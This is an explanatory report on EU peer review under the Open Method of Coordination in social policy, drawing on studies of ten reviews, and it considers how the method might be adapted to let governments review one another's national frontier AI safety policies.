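# EU Peer Review under the Open Method of Coordination as a Template for Reviewing National Frontier AI Safety Policies

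## What is the Open Method of Coordination, and why compare it with AI policy?

The Open Method of Coordination (OMC) is a way for EU governments to coordinate policies that each still controls. They agree on common objectives, choose indicators to measure progress, report on what they have done and discuss one another's policies. No binding law or sanction enforces any of this. One part of the method is peer review, in which a host country presents one of its policies, and officials and experts from other countries (the peer countries) examine it. EU states have used peer review to discuss homelessness, disability and long-term care. Could governments examine one another's policies on the safety of the most capable AI systems in the same way?

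The comparison is worth making because in both EU social policy and AI safety policy worldwide, governments face many of the same problems, but no authority can impose one solution on all of them. The EU has more than two decades of experience with what governments can do without such an authority. But it started with things that AI policy lacks internationally, including a treaty, shared statistics and a permanent executive, the European Commission, to organise the work.

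### Why the EU devised the method

The EU can act only where its member states have given it the power, and they have kept most of social policy for themselves. Vanhercke and Lelie, in *Benchmarking social Europe a decade on*, point to Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which provides for cooperation on social policy while "excluding any harmonisation" of national laws. The EU may set minimum requirements, but on some subjects only if every government agrees. Lelie and Vanhercke (2013) add in *Inside the Social OMC's Learning Tools* that national interests, political sensitivities and widely varying welfare systems left governments and EU institutions unwilling or unable to legislate. Their account is sympathetic and partly an insider's, since Peter Lelie worked on the Open Method of Coordination at the Commission from 2006 to 2010.

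The EU first used the method for employment policy. A 1993 Commission white paper put employment on the agenda, a 1994 summit in Essen introduced joint monitoring, and the Treaty of Amsterdam added a chapter on employment. In November 1997 the European Council, made up of the EU heads of state or government, met in Luxembourg and decided to apply that chapter before the member states had ratified the treaty.

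The leaders took economic policy as their model. Governments preparing for the single currency had already accepted common targets for inflation, deficits and debt, and some wanted a matching target for unemployment. Maria João Rodrigues, who coordinated the Lisbon summit for the Portuguese government, writes in *The Open Method of Coordination as a New Governance Tool* (2001) that this proved impossible. The same month, the British minister Andrew Smith told Parliament that the UK welcomed "growing recognition" that EU-wide numerical targets on employment and unemployment were inappropriate (Hansard, 1997).

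The governments could accept a set of guidelines on what each of them should do. Some of these included numbers, such as a commitment to offer every unemployed young person training, a job or similar help within six months. The European Council (1997) laid down a procedure in which each government would write the guidelines into a national action plan, and ministers would review every year how the governments had applied them. The compromise has a fairly direct parallel in AI, where governments that cannot agree on how much risk is acceptable might still agree on steps that each of them should take.

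The method got its name in Lisbon in March 2000, when the leaders extended the approach to other fields, including social exclusion, research and the information society. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000) list four elements:

- guidelines for the Union, with timetables
- indicators and benchmarks for comparing good practice
- national and regional targets and measures that translate the guidelines
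- "periodic monitoring, evaluation and peer review organised as mutual learning processes".

The treaties do not define the OMC, so this paragraph of a summit communiqué still serves as its definition. "Open" refers mainly to the freedom the method leaves countries. As Rodrigues explains, they can share an indicator, such as research spending as a share of national income, but set different targets based on where they start.

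*Involving Experts in the Process of National Policy Convergence* (2001), by the European Commission's Working Group 4a, gives three cases where coordination suits a problem better than law: subjects close to national identity or culture, fields where national arrangements differ so much that a single law would be wholly disproportionate to its aim, and fields where governments are not yet ready for common legislation but might be later. Frontier AI has little to do with national identity, but it fits the other two descriptions, at least outside the EU, which already has an AI Act. The working group also warned against using coordination simply to avoid more binding instruments. That warning applies to AI too, since a government that prefers not to regulate could welcome a friendly review for that reason.

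### How the cycle works

In social policy the cycle typically took three years, and it ran in its full form between 2000 and 2010.

The Open Method of Coordination began with common objectives, such as health care that is accessible, of good quality and financially sustainable. The wording was vague because every government had to accept it. Critics objected to this vagueness, but Lelie and Vanhercke argue that it gave governments from across the political spectrum somewhere to start.

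Officials from all member states and the Commission then worked out common indicators. The choice of indicator could change which countries looked successful. The main poverty measure counted people whose income fell below a threshold tied to their own country's median income. After ten countries joined the EU in 2004, some of them scored among the best on this measure because their incomes were fairly equal, even though their general standard of living was low. In 2009 the governments agreed on a second measure, which counts people in households that cannot afford three or more of nine items, including adequate heating, a washing machine and a week's holiday away from home each year.

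National reports followed. Each government explained how it meant to pursue the objectives, and a shared template made the reports easier to compare.

The Commission combined the results in a joint report, which it discussed with the governments and with European networks of non-governmental organisations before ministers approved it. The treaty did not provide for recommendations to individual countries on social protection, so the report named "challenges" for each country instead. Lelie and Vanhercke counted the subjects of the challenges named between 2002 and 2009. The most common was better monitoring, which came up 58 times. They suspect that the Commission sometimes called for it as a polite way to draw attention to doubtful policies.

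Peer review took two forms within this cycle. After each round of national reports, delegates from every member state met, usually in Brussels, to question one another about the reports, and the Commission included the main points in the joint report. A government could also volunteer to host a review of one of its policies, typically with seven or eight peer countries. About eight to ten of these hosted reviews took place each year, and they were less closely linked to the joint report. The hosted review is the more natural model for AI policy because a government can submit a single policy for review without first agreeing to common objectives, indicators and regular reports.

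The hosted reviews have also outlasted much of the process around them. After 2010 the national social reports became voluntary, and *The soft use of the Open Method of Coordination* (Strati, 2012) found that only 16 member states had submitted one by the end of July 2012. The joint report shrank to occasional reports on particular themes. The European Commission still describes the reviews as "a key instrument" of the OMC in social policy and lists two for January 2026, one in Berlin on access to goods and services for people with disabilities and one in Athens on long-term care.

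### Learning, accountability and verification

Governments can let outsiders examine a policy for different reasons, and the reason determines what the outsiders need to see. Suppose a host country tells its reviewers that a government institute tests every major AI model before release.

If the purpose is learning, the reviewers will ask how the institute obtained access to the models, what the tests cost and whether the arrangement would work in their own countries. They can learn much of this from the host's own account, provided it is candid. If the purpose is accountability, they will compare the host's conduct with a promise or an agreed standard and state whether the government has met it. Verification is more demanding still, because the reviewers would have to establish for themselves that the tests took place and what the results were. They would need access to records that the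 host has not selected.

The EU designed its peer reviews for learning, as the Lisbon text states. Rodrigues wrote in 2001 that the method's purpose was to help member states improve their own policies, not to produce a general ranking of them. The European Commission now expects the reviews to assess whether a practice is effective, contributes to EU objectives and could work in other countries. Assessing effectiveness does require a judgement, but the host country chooses the practice and supplies much of the evidence.

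Other parts of the cycle added some accountability. The joint reports ranked countries on the common indicators, and governments disliked the rankings enough that a 2008 report on child poverty opened with an assurance that it had not used the indicators "to name and shame".

Outsiders did very little to verify governments' reports by inspecting their records. The leaders at Luxembourg spoke of "verifiable" targets, but they proposed to monitor them with comparable statistics. The EU later developed a common survey of incomes and living conditions, and independent experts in each country sent the Commission confidential assessments of what their governments had reported. Reviewers could therefore debate whether a poverty programme worked without first having to find out how many people were poor.

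AI policy has no agreed equivalent. The nearest thing is the country scores that outside researchers have begun to produce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses indicators such as membership of the international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test and study advanced AI), participation in joint evaluations and public consultation on legislation. Governments did not negotiate these indicators among themselves, as EU states did with theirs. Many of the indicators also record that a government has joined or published something, which is weak evidence of whether the models developed in that country are safe.

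Writing on international AI governance tends to start from verification rather than learning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for instance, proposes a treaty with compulsory audits of models and of companies' security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a body checking compliance with a treaty has quite different needs from a domestic regulator. Some proposals mix verification with learning. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes as models both the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific findings, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, under which states accept limits on what they may do. An EU-style peer review would be closer to the climate panel, but it would assess a government's policy rather than the state of the science.

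### What an AI review would examine

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The models that fit this definition change over time, and a three-year cycle like the EU's would span several generations of them. A developer is a company or other body, such as OpenAI, that trains frontier models.

A national frontier AI safety policy consists of the laws, agreements, institutions and practices a government uses to manage severe risks from frontier models, such as their use in major cyberattacks or a loss of human control over them. Britain's arrangement, in which a government institute tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation, is only one part of such a policy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions and concludes that an assessment should cover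 the whole portfolio of measures, fixed at a stated date, rather than only the most prominent law. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, the United States relies on executive action and existing agencies, and China spreads its rules across the regulation of platforms, content, cybersecurity and data. EU member states share a large part of their portfolios because the AI Act applies to all of them. An EU-style hosted review covers one policy at a time, so it would probably have to pick a single element, such as testing before release, and explain how the rest of the portfolio affects it.

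Internal evidence is unpublished material that a developer holds, such as incident records, monitoring data and the results of tests of whether a new model can break into computer networks. It also includes access to unreleased models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that organisations that build or deploy models check themselves by default. Where independent checks exist, they happen at certification or formal assessment, not during development. The study also counts thirty provisions that give a national authority a duty to evaluate. Even so, much of the evidence on whether a policy works originates inside the companies, and a host government may never have seen it. A ministry that presents a homelessness programme to its EU peers can usually get evidence more easily, because it can commission an evaluation or bring in people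 who use the service.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that names the OMC as the template for reviewing frontier AI safety policies. Lelie and Vanhercke mention proposals to use the method elsewhere, by economists who wanted to strengthen the G20 and political scientists who considered it for Canada. The closest suggestion about AI is in Axel Voss' *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'* (2022). Voss, a member of the European Parliament, observed that the EU lacked the power to legislate on everything an AI strategy required, and called for a political process like the Lisbon agenda to pull the slower member states along. His aim was to make Europe more competitive in AI. The EU's existing monitoring of national AI strategies has a similar emphasis. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on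 interviews with policymakers and a survey to examine how member states foster AI development and adoption.

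## What happens in an EU peer review?

The hosted reviews are part of the work of the Social Protection Committee, a group of senior officials from every member state and the Commission.

The European Commission's *Host Country Assessment* (2012) describes the procedure in detail. Sebastiano Sabato and Bart Vanhercke of the European Social Observatory compared ten reviews held between 2004 and 2010, using 106 interviews and the papers from each review. The basic procedure seems to have changed little since then, although there are now fewer reviews.

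### How a review gets onto the calendar

Each year the Commission wrote a paper on the priority issues in social policy. Governments commented on it and offered to host reviews on particular subjects. They then indicated which of the proposed reviews they wanted to attend, and the Commission decided the final list based on those preferences. No government had to host or attend. The host proposed the subject, but the Commission could influence the choice by setting the priorities and by deciding the final list.

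The committee still plans the reviews a year at a time. The Council of the European Union's *2026 Work Programme of the Social Protection Committee* (2026) provisionally schedules a discussion of the 2027 reviews for a September 2026 meeting in Dublin.

Hosts volunteered, sometimes after others had encouraged them. In 2008 the Commission wanted governments to take more interest in social impact assessment, which means estimating how a proposed law would affect things like poverty. It encouraged Slovakia to host a review on the subject even though Slovakia had not finished developing its own method. European NGO networks also lobbied for subjects, sometimes together with the Commission. Their lobbying was more likely to succeed in years when the committee's members had little interest in the programme.

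Hosts also had their own reasons for holding a review. In 2005 the Czech government presented a programme of social work in excluded neighbourhoods, while the EU and other international organisations were criticising its record on integrating the Roma. Bavaria proposed Germany's 2010 review of quality in long-term care because it strongly disagreed with the federal government's 2008 reform, and the two governments used the meeting partly to discuss their differences in front of foreign colleagues. A federal government and a state that disagree about AI regulation might find a review useful for the same reason.

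Five of the ten policies under review were specific programmes, two were general policy approaches, two were reforms and one was a method of evaluation. They had been running for almost four years on average. The newest were a year old, and the oldest, Britain's Sure Start programme for young children in deprived areas, was eight.

Only three of the ten reviews had a large body of evaluation results. In the others, the host had only preliminary data, so a government with little evidence about the effects of its AI policy would not be an unusual host. However, the Czech, Irish and Slovak hosts lacked evaluations because nobody had completed them yet, whereas AI companies already hold some of the evidence that governments lack.

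### What a host can use a review for

According to the European Commission, a host can use a review either to present a practice it considers good or to ask for advice while preparing a major reform, a new programme or a new institution.

The programme already had these two uses around 2010, when Nigel Meager described it in *Peer reviews in EU social protection and social inclusion*. Meager was a director at the Institute for Employment Studies, a British research institute that helped to run the reviews. When a host presents a good practice, he explains, the reviewers also look for flaws in it, for instance by comparing it with policies in their own countries. A host that wants advice instead looks for good practices elsewhere.

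Britain's 2004 review of its Rough Sleepers Unit is a clear example of the first use. The government had already met its target of cutting the number of rough sleepers in England by two thirds, and it presented the unit as a success. Slovakia's review was closer to the second use. Slovakia was still piloting its method when the peers met, and the government approved a final version two years later.

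Many reviews combined the two. Norway considered its Qualification Programme, which helped vulnerable people into work, to be good practice, but knew it had shortcomings and wanted an outside opinion on them. The title of the January 2026 review in Athens refers to "addressing regional disparities and expanding care services" in Greek long-term care, which suggests that the Greek government wanted advice at least as much as it wanted to present a success.

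For AI, the second use looks easier to start with. A government drafting rules on testing before release could ask its peers for advice without showing that its current arrangements work.

### The participants and their papers

On average, eight countries, including the host, took part in each of the ten reviews. The number ranged from six in Sweden to ten in Germany. Meetings usually had between 30 and 40 people, though the review of Sure Start had about 25 and the review of a Spanish programme against discrimination had 46. Participants generally preferred the smaller meetings because they could discuss things in more depth.

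| Participant | Role | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Presents the policy, often with a large delegation that includes senior officials and the people who run it | Host country paper |
| Thematic expert | Independent specialist who considers the policy from an EU-wide perspective | Discussion paper |
| Peer countries' officials and experts | Question the host and compare its policy with their own | Comment papers |
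| Stakeholder organisations, mainly EU-level NGO networks | Comment on the policy, often for the people it affects | Comment papers |
| European Commission | Decides the list of reviews, pays for their organisation and takes part in the discussion | Publishes the synthesis report |
| Contractor | Organises the meeting and works with the host and the thematic expert | None of its own before the meeting |

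An expert from the host country who is independent of its government usually attends as well. The German review of 2010 had three national experts instead of one, but two of them represented the federal and Bavarian ministries that organised the review.

The Commission hired a group of consultancies and research institutes to run the reviews. From 2007 to 2013 it funded the reviews through PROGRESS, the EU's funding programme for employment and social policy. The group paid the thematic experts. Several of them complained that they had too little time to write the discussion paper, and some spent about twice as many hours on it as their fee covered.

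The thematic expert depends heavily on the host. Before the 2007 Irish review, the expert knew little about its subject, the Social Inclusion Forum, an event where the government consulted the public and voluntary organisations on its plans to reduce poverty. Irish officials and the contractor held a preparatory meeting in Dublin, which the expert found very useful for drafting the paper. In Spain the same year, the thematic expert never received the host country paper, got unclear instructions and did not feel entirely free to express an opinion. The expert resigned, and the review went ahead with an incomplete discussion paper and no thematic expert.

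An expert on an AI policy would need this kind of help even more, because much of what a government institute does with unreleased models is not in any public document.

The comment papers were the weakest part of the written work. Some were very short or had little to do with the questions under discussion. Others arrived late or not at all, and Belgium and Slovakia submitted none for the Irish review. The contractor had no power to ask for a better version. Peer countries then spent meeting time on basic facts about their own systems that they should have put in writing.

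The host's delegation usually included people directly responsible for the policy, but it was less clear that the officials sent by peer countries could influence policy at home, or even pass on what they had heard.

### Two days in the host country

The meeting normally lasts two days. The ten reviews had similar agendas. They began with presentations of the host's policy and of the EU's work on the subject, followed by responses from the peer countries and stakeholder organisations. Participants then went on a site visit, split into working groups for more detailed discussion and reported back to the full group. At the end, they discussed whether the policy could work elsewhere.

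Hosts could use the time differently. In Slovakia, participants spent relatively little time on the Slovak method, which few of them considered a good practice. They discussed each country's arrangements instead, and spent the whole second day on how governments in general might develop such methods.

Eight of the ten reviews included a site visit. The reviews in Slovakia and Germany had none because the organisers thought the subjects too theoretical. Participants valued every visit highly except the one in the British review of 2004. In Ireland, they attended the Social Inclusion Forum itself. But participants see a place that someone has selected. Sweden presented its policy of letting older people choose their care provider, and took participants to a city that had already introduced it and was run by the parties in national government. Some cities run by social democrats had decided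 against the policy. Visitors to an AI safety institute would likewise see the tests and staff that the host had chosen to show them.

Participants regularly found the meetings too short. Some wanted to use the visits to talk to front-line staff and people using the service, but longer visits left less time for the meeting. When the agenda was too full, as in Britain in 2004 and in Spain, there was also little time for informal conversation. The discussion was usually in English, sometimes with interpretation for the hosts, so officials who did not speak English well could contribute less.

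The Commission publishes a synthesis report after the meeting. Around 2010, the programme's website also carried the full documentation from recent reviews. The Commission's public description of the reviews contains no rule on whether a host may ask for changes before publication, or whether a peer country or NGO may publish its own view. Governments reviewing AI policy would probably have to settle both questions before the first meeting, because some of the material could help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets.

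### How NGOs take part

NGOs have no formal say in which reviews take place. They can suggest subjects and lobby for them, but governments make the offers and the Commission decides. Once a review is on the list, NGOs may be able to attend the meeting, submit a comment paper and speak in the discussions.

The organisers invited EU-level stakeholder representatives, including the European Anti-Poverty Network and the European Network Against Racism, to all ten meetings covered by the European Commission's 2012 assessment. National stakeholders were systematically invited to only five: the Czech, Irish, Spanish, Swedish and Norwegian reviews.

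Even in those five, the reasons for inviting them varied. The Czech and Spanish programmes relied on NGOs to run them, so NGOs were more or less certain to attend. Sweden invited a pensioners' organisation and the association of local and regional authorities. Norway had two representatives of a national NGO who had lived in poverty. Other participants found their contribution very useful, but the two complained that they had little time to speak. In Ireland, each country's officials came with an independent expert, who was often from an NGO.

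Belgium was a borderline case. It invited a federal anti-poverty service that works closely with NGOs but is a public body, and the European Anti-Poverty Network's representative was also a leading figure in the network's Belgian branch.

The organisers of the Slovak review thought a general discussion of methods did not need Slovak NGOs, although some participants disagreed. Germany left out care providers, trade unions and insurers to keep the discussion free of ideological agendas.

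The current wording leaves the organisers similar discretion. According to the committee's annual report for 2025, which the Council of the European Union published, relevant stakeholders attend "where appropriate". NGOs have a firmer position in the committee's wider work, because the committee systematically invites them to exchange views on the Commission's main packages of economic and social policy proposals each spring and autumn.

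An organisation that helps to deliver a policy has different interests in a review from one that represents the people the policy affects. At a review in Dublin in October 2024, Ireland presented Housing First, which gives homeless people with complex needs long-term housing and support. NGOs that helped to run the programme took part and could explain how it worked in practice, but they also had a stake in its success. A review of an AI policy would face the same problem with a non-profit organisation that tests models under a government contract, so the organisers would need to invite critics separately.

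NGOs have sometimes organised their own events called peer reviews, separate from the committee's. *Report and Recommendations from the Peer Review on Active Inclusion* (Frazer, 2018) describes one that the European Minimum Income Network ran in Madrid with EU money. Speakers presented the experience of Spain, the Netherlands and Denmark, and the participants drew up recommendations for the EU and for national governments.

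### Two recent reviews: Riga and Berlin

Latvia's Ministry of Welfare hosted a review in Riga on 4 and 5 July 2024 on the adequacy of minimum income, the benefit a state pays to people with little or no other income. The Commission's department for employment and social affairs organised the event, and representatives and experts came from seven peer countries, including Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus and Lithuania.

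EU governments have agreed in general terms that a minimum income should allow people to live in dignity. In Riga, they discussed how to define "basic needs" and "life in dignity" so that a ministry could apply the terms. AI policy has a similar difficulty with phrases such as "unacceptable risk", because somebody has to decide which test results would qualify.

The results went to other governments before they went to the public. In September 2024, the organisers of an online meeting presented them to the Minimum Income Network, a working group with experts from all member states. The European Commission's synthesis report, *Specific analytical support for the Social Protection Committee peer review meeting* (2024), followed on 15 October, a little over three months after the Riga meeting. The working group later supplied information on national schemes for a joint report by the committee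 and the Commission. The discussion in Riga may have informed EU policy work in this way, but this does not show that any government changed its benefits as a result.

The Berlin review was smaller. According to EU Reporter's *Peer Review* (2026), it took place on 19 and 20 January 2026 with four peer countries: Belgium, Spain, Hungary and Slovenia. Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had proposed it, and the committee originally expected it in early November 2025.

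The participants discussed two legal concepts relating to access to goods and services for people with disabilities. Accessibility means designing things from the start so that people with disabilities can use them, for example by building a shop entrance without steps. Reasonable accommodation means making an adjustment for a particular person who needs one. They considered what each concept contributes to equal access, how to write both into law and how to apply them in particular sectors.

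EU Reporter carried a notice of the Berlin meeting at the end of January. According to the notice, the documents would be online shortly, so outsiders had to wait for more detail.

### The employment programme and changes since 2012

Employment policy has its own Mutual Learning Programme, part of the European Employment Strategy that EU leaders launched in Luxembourg in 1997. The social reviews follow its model, so they differ mainly in subject matter, and even the subjects overlap. In 2008 and 2009, for example, the social programme reviewed German policies to help women return to work and a British strategy against unemployment and child poverty.

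Employment and social policy reviews now share an organiser. A consortium under the Austrian firm ÖSB Consulting ran the social reviews from 2006. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research says it is working with the consultancy ICF and a third partner, IRS, under a 2022 to 2026 contract to support peer reviews and other learning events in both fields. Under the previous contract, from 2016 to 2021, ICF and its partners organised about 100 events. They provide country papers as well as thematic ones, which may give them more control over quality than the earlier contractor had over the comment papers.

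The hosted social reviews have become less frequent, from up to ten a year to three in the year before the committee's 2025 report, which lists Vienna, Dublin and Oslo. Some are also smaller. Vienna and, later, Berlin each had four peer countries, although Dublin still had seven. A review can now consist entirely of a study visit to the organisations that develop and deliver a policy, whereas the visit used to be one item on the agenda.

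Governments also learn from one another through thematic mutual learning events, which the committee distinguishes from peer reviews. These events look at one subject across many countries, may include every member state and can take place online. Some subjects also have permanent networks. The minimum income network began meeting regularly in 2019 and became a formal working group of the committee in 2021. A network like this can return to a subject several times a year, which would suit a field that changes as quickly as AI, but it gives less attention to any single country's policy than a peer review does.

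The committee's 2026 work programme also provides for using peer review results, "where appropriate", when the committee examines what governments have done about EU recommendations in its field. The EU issues these recommendations to individual countries through the European Semester, a yearly cycle of economic and social policy coordination that began in 2011. Information that a host shared for the sake of learning could therefore be used later to hold it to account. A government would want to know whether that could happen before deciding how much to tell its peers about a weakness in its AI policy.

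## How frank are the EU reviews, and have they changed policy?

Discussion at the EU reviews was often critical, even when the host had set out to show off a success. The reviews had only a small effect on policy. Researchers who followed ten of them in depth found two modest improvements in host countries that they could plausibly link to the meetings, and four cases in which a visiting country seems to have borrowed something it heard about there.

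Two research institutes, the Public Policy and Management Institute and the European Social Observatory, carried out the study, funded by the European Commission. *Analysis and Follow-up of Mutual Learning in the Context of Peer Review* (2012) summarises it. One part is Sabato and Vanhercke's comparison of the ten reviews' effects on the hosts. They also wrote the European Commission's *Peer Country Assessment* (2012), about what the visitors did after returning home.

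### How the researchers tested claims of influence

The researchers first mapped all 58 reviews held between 2004 and 2010, using minutes, papers and participants' answers to questionnaires. They then chose ten that dealt with a particular national policy. They wanted a range of subjects and welfare systems, and deliberately included some that had not gone well. The Commission also made suggestions.

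About 70 visiting delegations attended the ten meetings. For each meeting, the researchers studied what happened afterwards in one visiting country. They picked countries that seemed likely to have learned something, where "something may be going on", such as those whose delegates had been very active or had said they would use what they heard. Four cases of borrowing out of ten is therefore not a success rate for visitors in general.

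Between August 2011 and March 2012, the researchers conducted 171 interviews, 65 of them about the visitors. Some interviewees made bold claims for a review, while others insisted that it had changed nothing. The researchers accepted a claim of influence only if they could find a link between the people who had attended and the people in charge of the reform, and those people were in a position to make the change. They checked denials with several interviewees because some officials have an interest in denying outside influence, especially from the EU. They also compared the interviews with evaluations, government reports and academic work.

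These checks could expose an implausible claim but could not prove that a review had caused a change. The study had no comparison group of similar countries that had not taken part. The European Commission's peer-country assessment concedes that there is no "smoking gun" for any of the four cases of borrowing.

The interviews also had problems. Some people were trying to remember a meeting from more than seven years earlier. Others had retired or changed jobs, found the subject politically sensitive or felt that the researchers were assessing their work. The researchers aimed for at least ten interviews for each host country but managed only five for the Czech Republic and six for Slovakia. They had four each for two of the visiting countries, Slovakia and Bulgaria. For the most recent reviews, there had been little time for any effects to appear.

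The Commission funded both the reviews and the study, and its officials commented on drafts, which is a reason for caution. However, the researchers still reported many unflattering findings, including a complete lack of follow-up. A single review, held in Ireland in 2007, accounts for one of the two improvements in host countries, one of the four cases of borrowing and much of the evidence that anyone used a review's results later. Vanhercke was the lead author of the case study on that review.

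### Showcasing and criticism

The researchers found some showcasing in eight of the ten reviews. It was stronger in the early years, when the organisers asked governments more explicitly for their best practices.

The clearest example was Britain's 2006 review of Sure Start, where the British delegation saw itself as the teacher and did not intend to change the programme in response to the visitors' comments. All the visiting countries except France had joined the EU recently and had very different welfare systems. Yet the review was one of only four in the peer review programme that at least 90 per cent of respondents rated very highly straight afterwards, so participants' satisfaction is evidently a poor measure of whether anyone challenged the host.

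The 2004 review of the Rough Sleepers Unit began in much the same way, but the visitors included Nordic officials who were working on homelessness policies of their own. They questioned whether a cut in the number of rough sleepers was the right measure of success, and asked why homeless people had so little part in the programme. They also asked whether it was acceptable to use coercion to get people off the streets, which became the most controversial subject of the meeting. One participant thought that the hosts had mentioned only the positive side, but most disagreed, and the participants discussed the problems anyway.

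Reviewers of an AI policy could ask similar questions without seeing confidential material. If a host reported that its institute had tested nine out of ten new frontier models before release, peers with their own institutes could ask how long each test took and whether the number of models tested was a sensible target.

Peers discussed evaluation at virtually every meeting, including those where the host had little data, because they could still see that results were missing. In Ireland, one of the strongest conclusions was that nobody had independently evaluated the Social Inclusion Forum's influence on policy.

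Government delegates avoided head-on attacks on one another. NGO representatives often made the most critical remarks, and the other participants generally valued this. The European Commission's host-country assessment describes their criticisms in five reviews and what happened afterwards:

| Review | What NGOs criticised | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, 2005 | The programme for excluded neighbourhoods had no systematic evaluation | Evaluation took up much of the meeting, and the programme later gained some evaluation tools |
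| Belgium, 2005 | The minimum income law focused on people under 25, gave social workers more power than claimants and led to jobs of doubtful quality | The law changed only marginally |
| Spain, 2007 | It was unclear whether the programme dealt with discrimination beyond employment | The Spanish delegation did not take up the question |
| Ireland, 2007 | Officials did not really let people in poverty participate, and some looked down on them | Other visitors disagreed with the criticism |
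| Norway, 2009 | Payments might be too low, and many people dropped out of the programme | Officials paid more attention to people who dropped out |

The Norwegian case is one of two improvements the researchers credit to a review. They do not count the Czech case, although the new evaluation tools were close to what the visitors had asked for.

Some of these critics had experienced the policy's effects themselves. Few people have that kind of experience with AI policy. Independent researchers who test released models come closest, but they usually have no first-hand knowledge of unreleased ones.

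### Site visits as a check on the host

Visits, which the researchers call a "reality check", often prompted new questions and changed the discussion that followed. During the Irish review, one British official attended the Social Inclusion Forum, the Irish government's consultation on poverty, and came away with an impression that the papers alone would hardly have given. The official thought that it "felt like a conference and not like a forum", and that it was probably less participatory than the Irish had made out.

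The visit also made the hosts easier to talk to. According to Ireland's independent expert, Irish officials spent most of the first day defending the forum. On the second day, after everyone had seen it and had dinner together, the officials were more open to criticism, and the visitors were more willing to criticise the forum but also more positive about it. Participants in other reviews also said that informal time helped build the trust needed for frank discussion.

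In Ireland, the visitors could watch what they had come to review. Reviewers visiting an AI safety institute would see its staff and methods, but would learn less about whether its advice had changed what a company did with a model.

### When the criticism did not get through

In some reviews, participants never openly discussed even the most glaring problems with the host's programme. Spain's review is the best documented failure. It covered a programme to combat discrimination, but the delegation preferred to talk about how well the programme was run and tried to avoid the subject of discrimination. A few months earlier, the Commission had formally put Spain on notice for failing to write two EU equality directives correctly into national law. The representative of the European Network Against Racism pressed the point in writing and at the meeting, without success. The review also had nobody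 to set the programme in its European context, because the thematic expert responsible for doing so had resigned.

The Commission could not force a subject onto the agenda either. At Germany's 2010 review of long-term care, the Commission's representative tried to raise a voluntary European framework for the quality of social services. The hosts did not think this was appropriate and quickly cut the discussion short.

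Making up for weak comment papers took time away from questioning the host.

The researchers also concluded that a review works badly when most visitors come from one type of welfare system and the host from another, and that a mixture works better. At Sweden's 2007 review of care for older people, the Dutch described personal budgets, which let people arrange their own care, and the Portuguese raised the role of families, which the Swedes might otherwise have overlooked. The Swedes had come to teach, but the Dutch budgets interested them enough that they sent a delegation to the Netherlands. However, by January 2012 the Dutch government was proposing to abolish the budgets or cut them back sharply to save money.

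### What changed in the host countries

Ireland made practical changes to its Social Inclusion Forum after visitors urged the government to be clearer about the forum's purpose. At the next forum, in 2008, the organisers shortened the opening speeches to leave more time for workshops, and told participants more about what had happened to their earlier suggestions. These improvements had little time to show results, because budget cuts after the economic crisis later reduced the forum from a full day to half a day.

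In Norway, an official said that the review had drawn attention to people who dropped out of the Qualification Programme and to those who needed further support after starting work. An evaluation in April 2011 found other improvements in the programme, including more systematic recruitment and more emphasis on getting people into jobs. The evidence therefore shows that officials thought harder about people who dropped out, but it does not show that fewer people dropped out.

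Half of the ten policies changed substantially after their reviews. The researchers could rarely connect the changes to the meetings, and some had been decided beforehand. Britain was already turning Sure Start into a national network of children's centres when the visitors arrived. Spain had already approved the next version of its programme, to run until 2013.

Timing mattered for visitors too, as delegates from countries in the middle of a reform were more motivated and learned more. Bulgaria attended the Spanish review to learn about programmes that use EU money, but the Commission approved Bulgaria's own programmes that same month. The researchers suggested setting money aside for reviews that could be arranged at short notice, early in a reform. Governments still writing their first rules for frontier AI would be well placed to use peer reviews, but not if they had to wait until the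 following year for one.

### Mirror effects

The researchers found more evidence of what they call mirror effects, in which people change their view of their own policy because they have to explain it to outsiders. This could begin before the meeting. An Irish official recalled that while preparing for the review, "we had to think why we are doing this". At the meeting, other countries asked whether the forum involved people in poverty only for show.

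Reviews could also make people less critical of their own country's practices. The same review seems to have improved some Irish NGOs' opinion of the forum, once they heard how little other countries did. Austrian officials went to Germany hoping to learn about quality in care homes. While answering questions there, they realised that some of their own practices, including their use of incentives instead of obligations, worked well.

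The evidence for mirror effects is weaker than the evidence for a change in a programme because it comes mostly from people's accounts of their own thinking. The European Commission's peer-country assessment cites earlier research which found that people are often unaware of or cannot remember what they have learned, and that those who say they have learned something frequently behave as before.

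Still, this effect would carry over to AI most easily, because it depends mainly on what the host has to explain. A ministry that had to write a paper on its testing arrangements might discover it did not know which models companies were using internally before release. It could then ask the companies, even if the reviewers never saw the answer.

### Approval from outside

Reviews also gave policies legitimacy. Norwegian officials said the visitors had confirmed they were on the right track. Bavaria gained support for its way of checking care homes, which differed from the German federal government's. In the Czech Republic, the central government had been struggling with local officials who delayed measures to include the Roma, and the review made both aware that the EU was watching.

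This kind of approval can go beyond the evidence. Irish politicians and officials took the fact that their forum was reviewed as proof that Europe saw it as a model. But Ireland had itself proposed the forum for review, and the reviewers had noted that it had not been independently evaluated. One senior Irish official admitted, "Sometimes you can believe your own publicity in the end".

A government could use a review of its AI policy in the same way. For example, it could truthfully tell its parliament that experts from eight countries had examined its safety testing, even if none of them had seen a test result.

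### What the visitors took home

According to *Analysis and Follow-up of Mutual Learning in the Context of Peer Review*, visiting governments clearly stated that they intended to use an idea from a review in around 10 to 20 cases a year. In another 15 to 25 cases, they called the ideas interesting. Many of the delegates who said this also listed obstacles, such as tight budgets or a different division of powers between national and local government.

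Delegates' statements about whether a practice was transferable are a poor guide to what their governments did. Polish delegates often described a practice as transferable and Belgian delegates hardly ever did, yet Belgium is one of the four countries that the researchers believe borrowed something.

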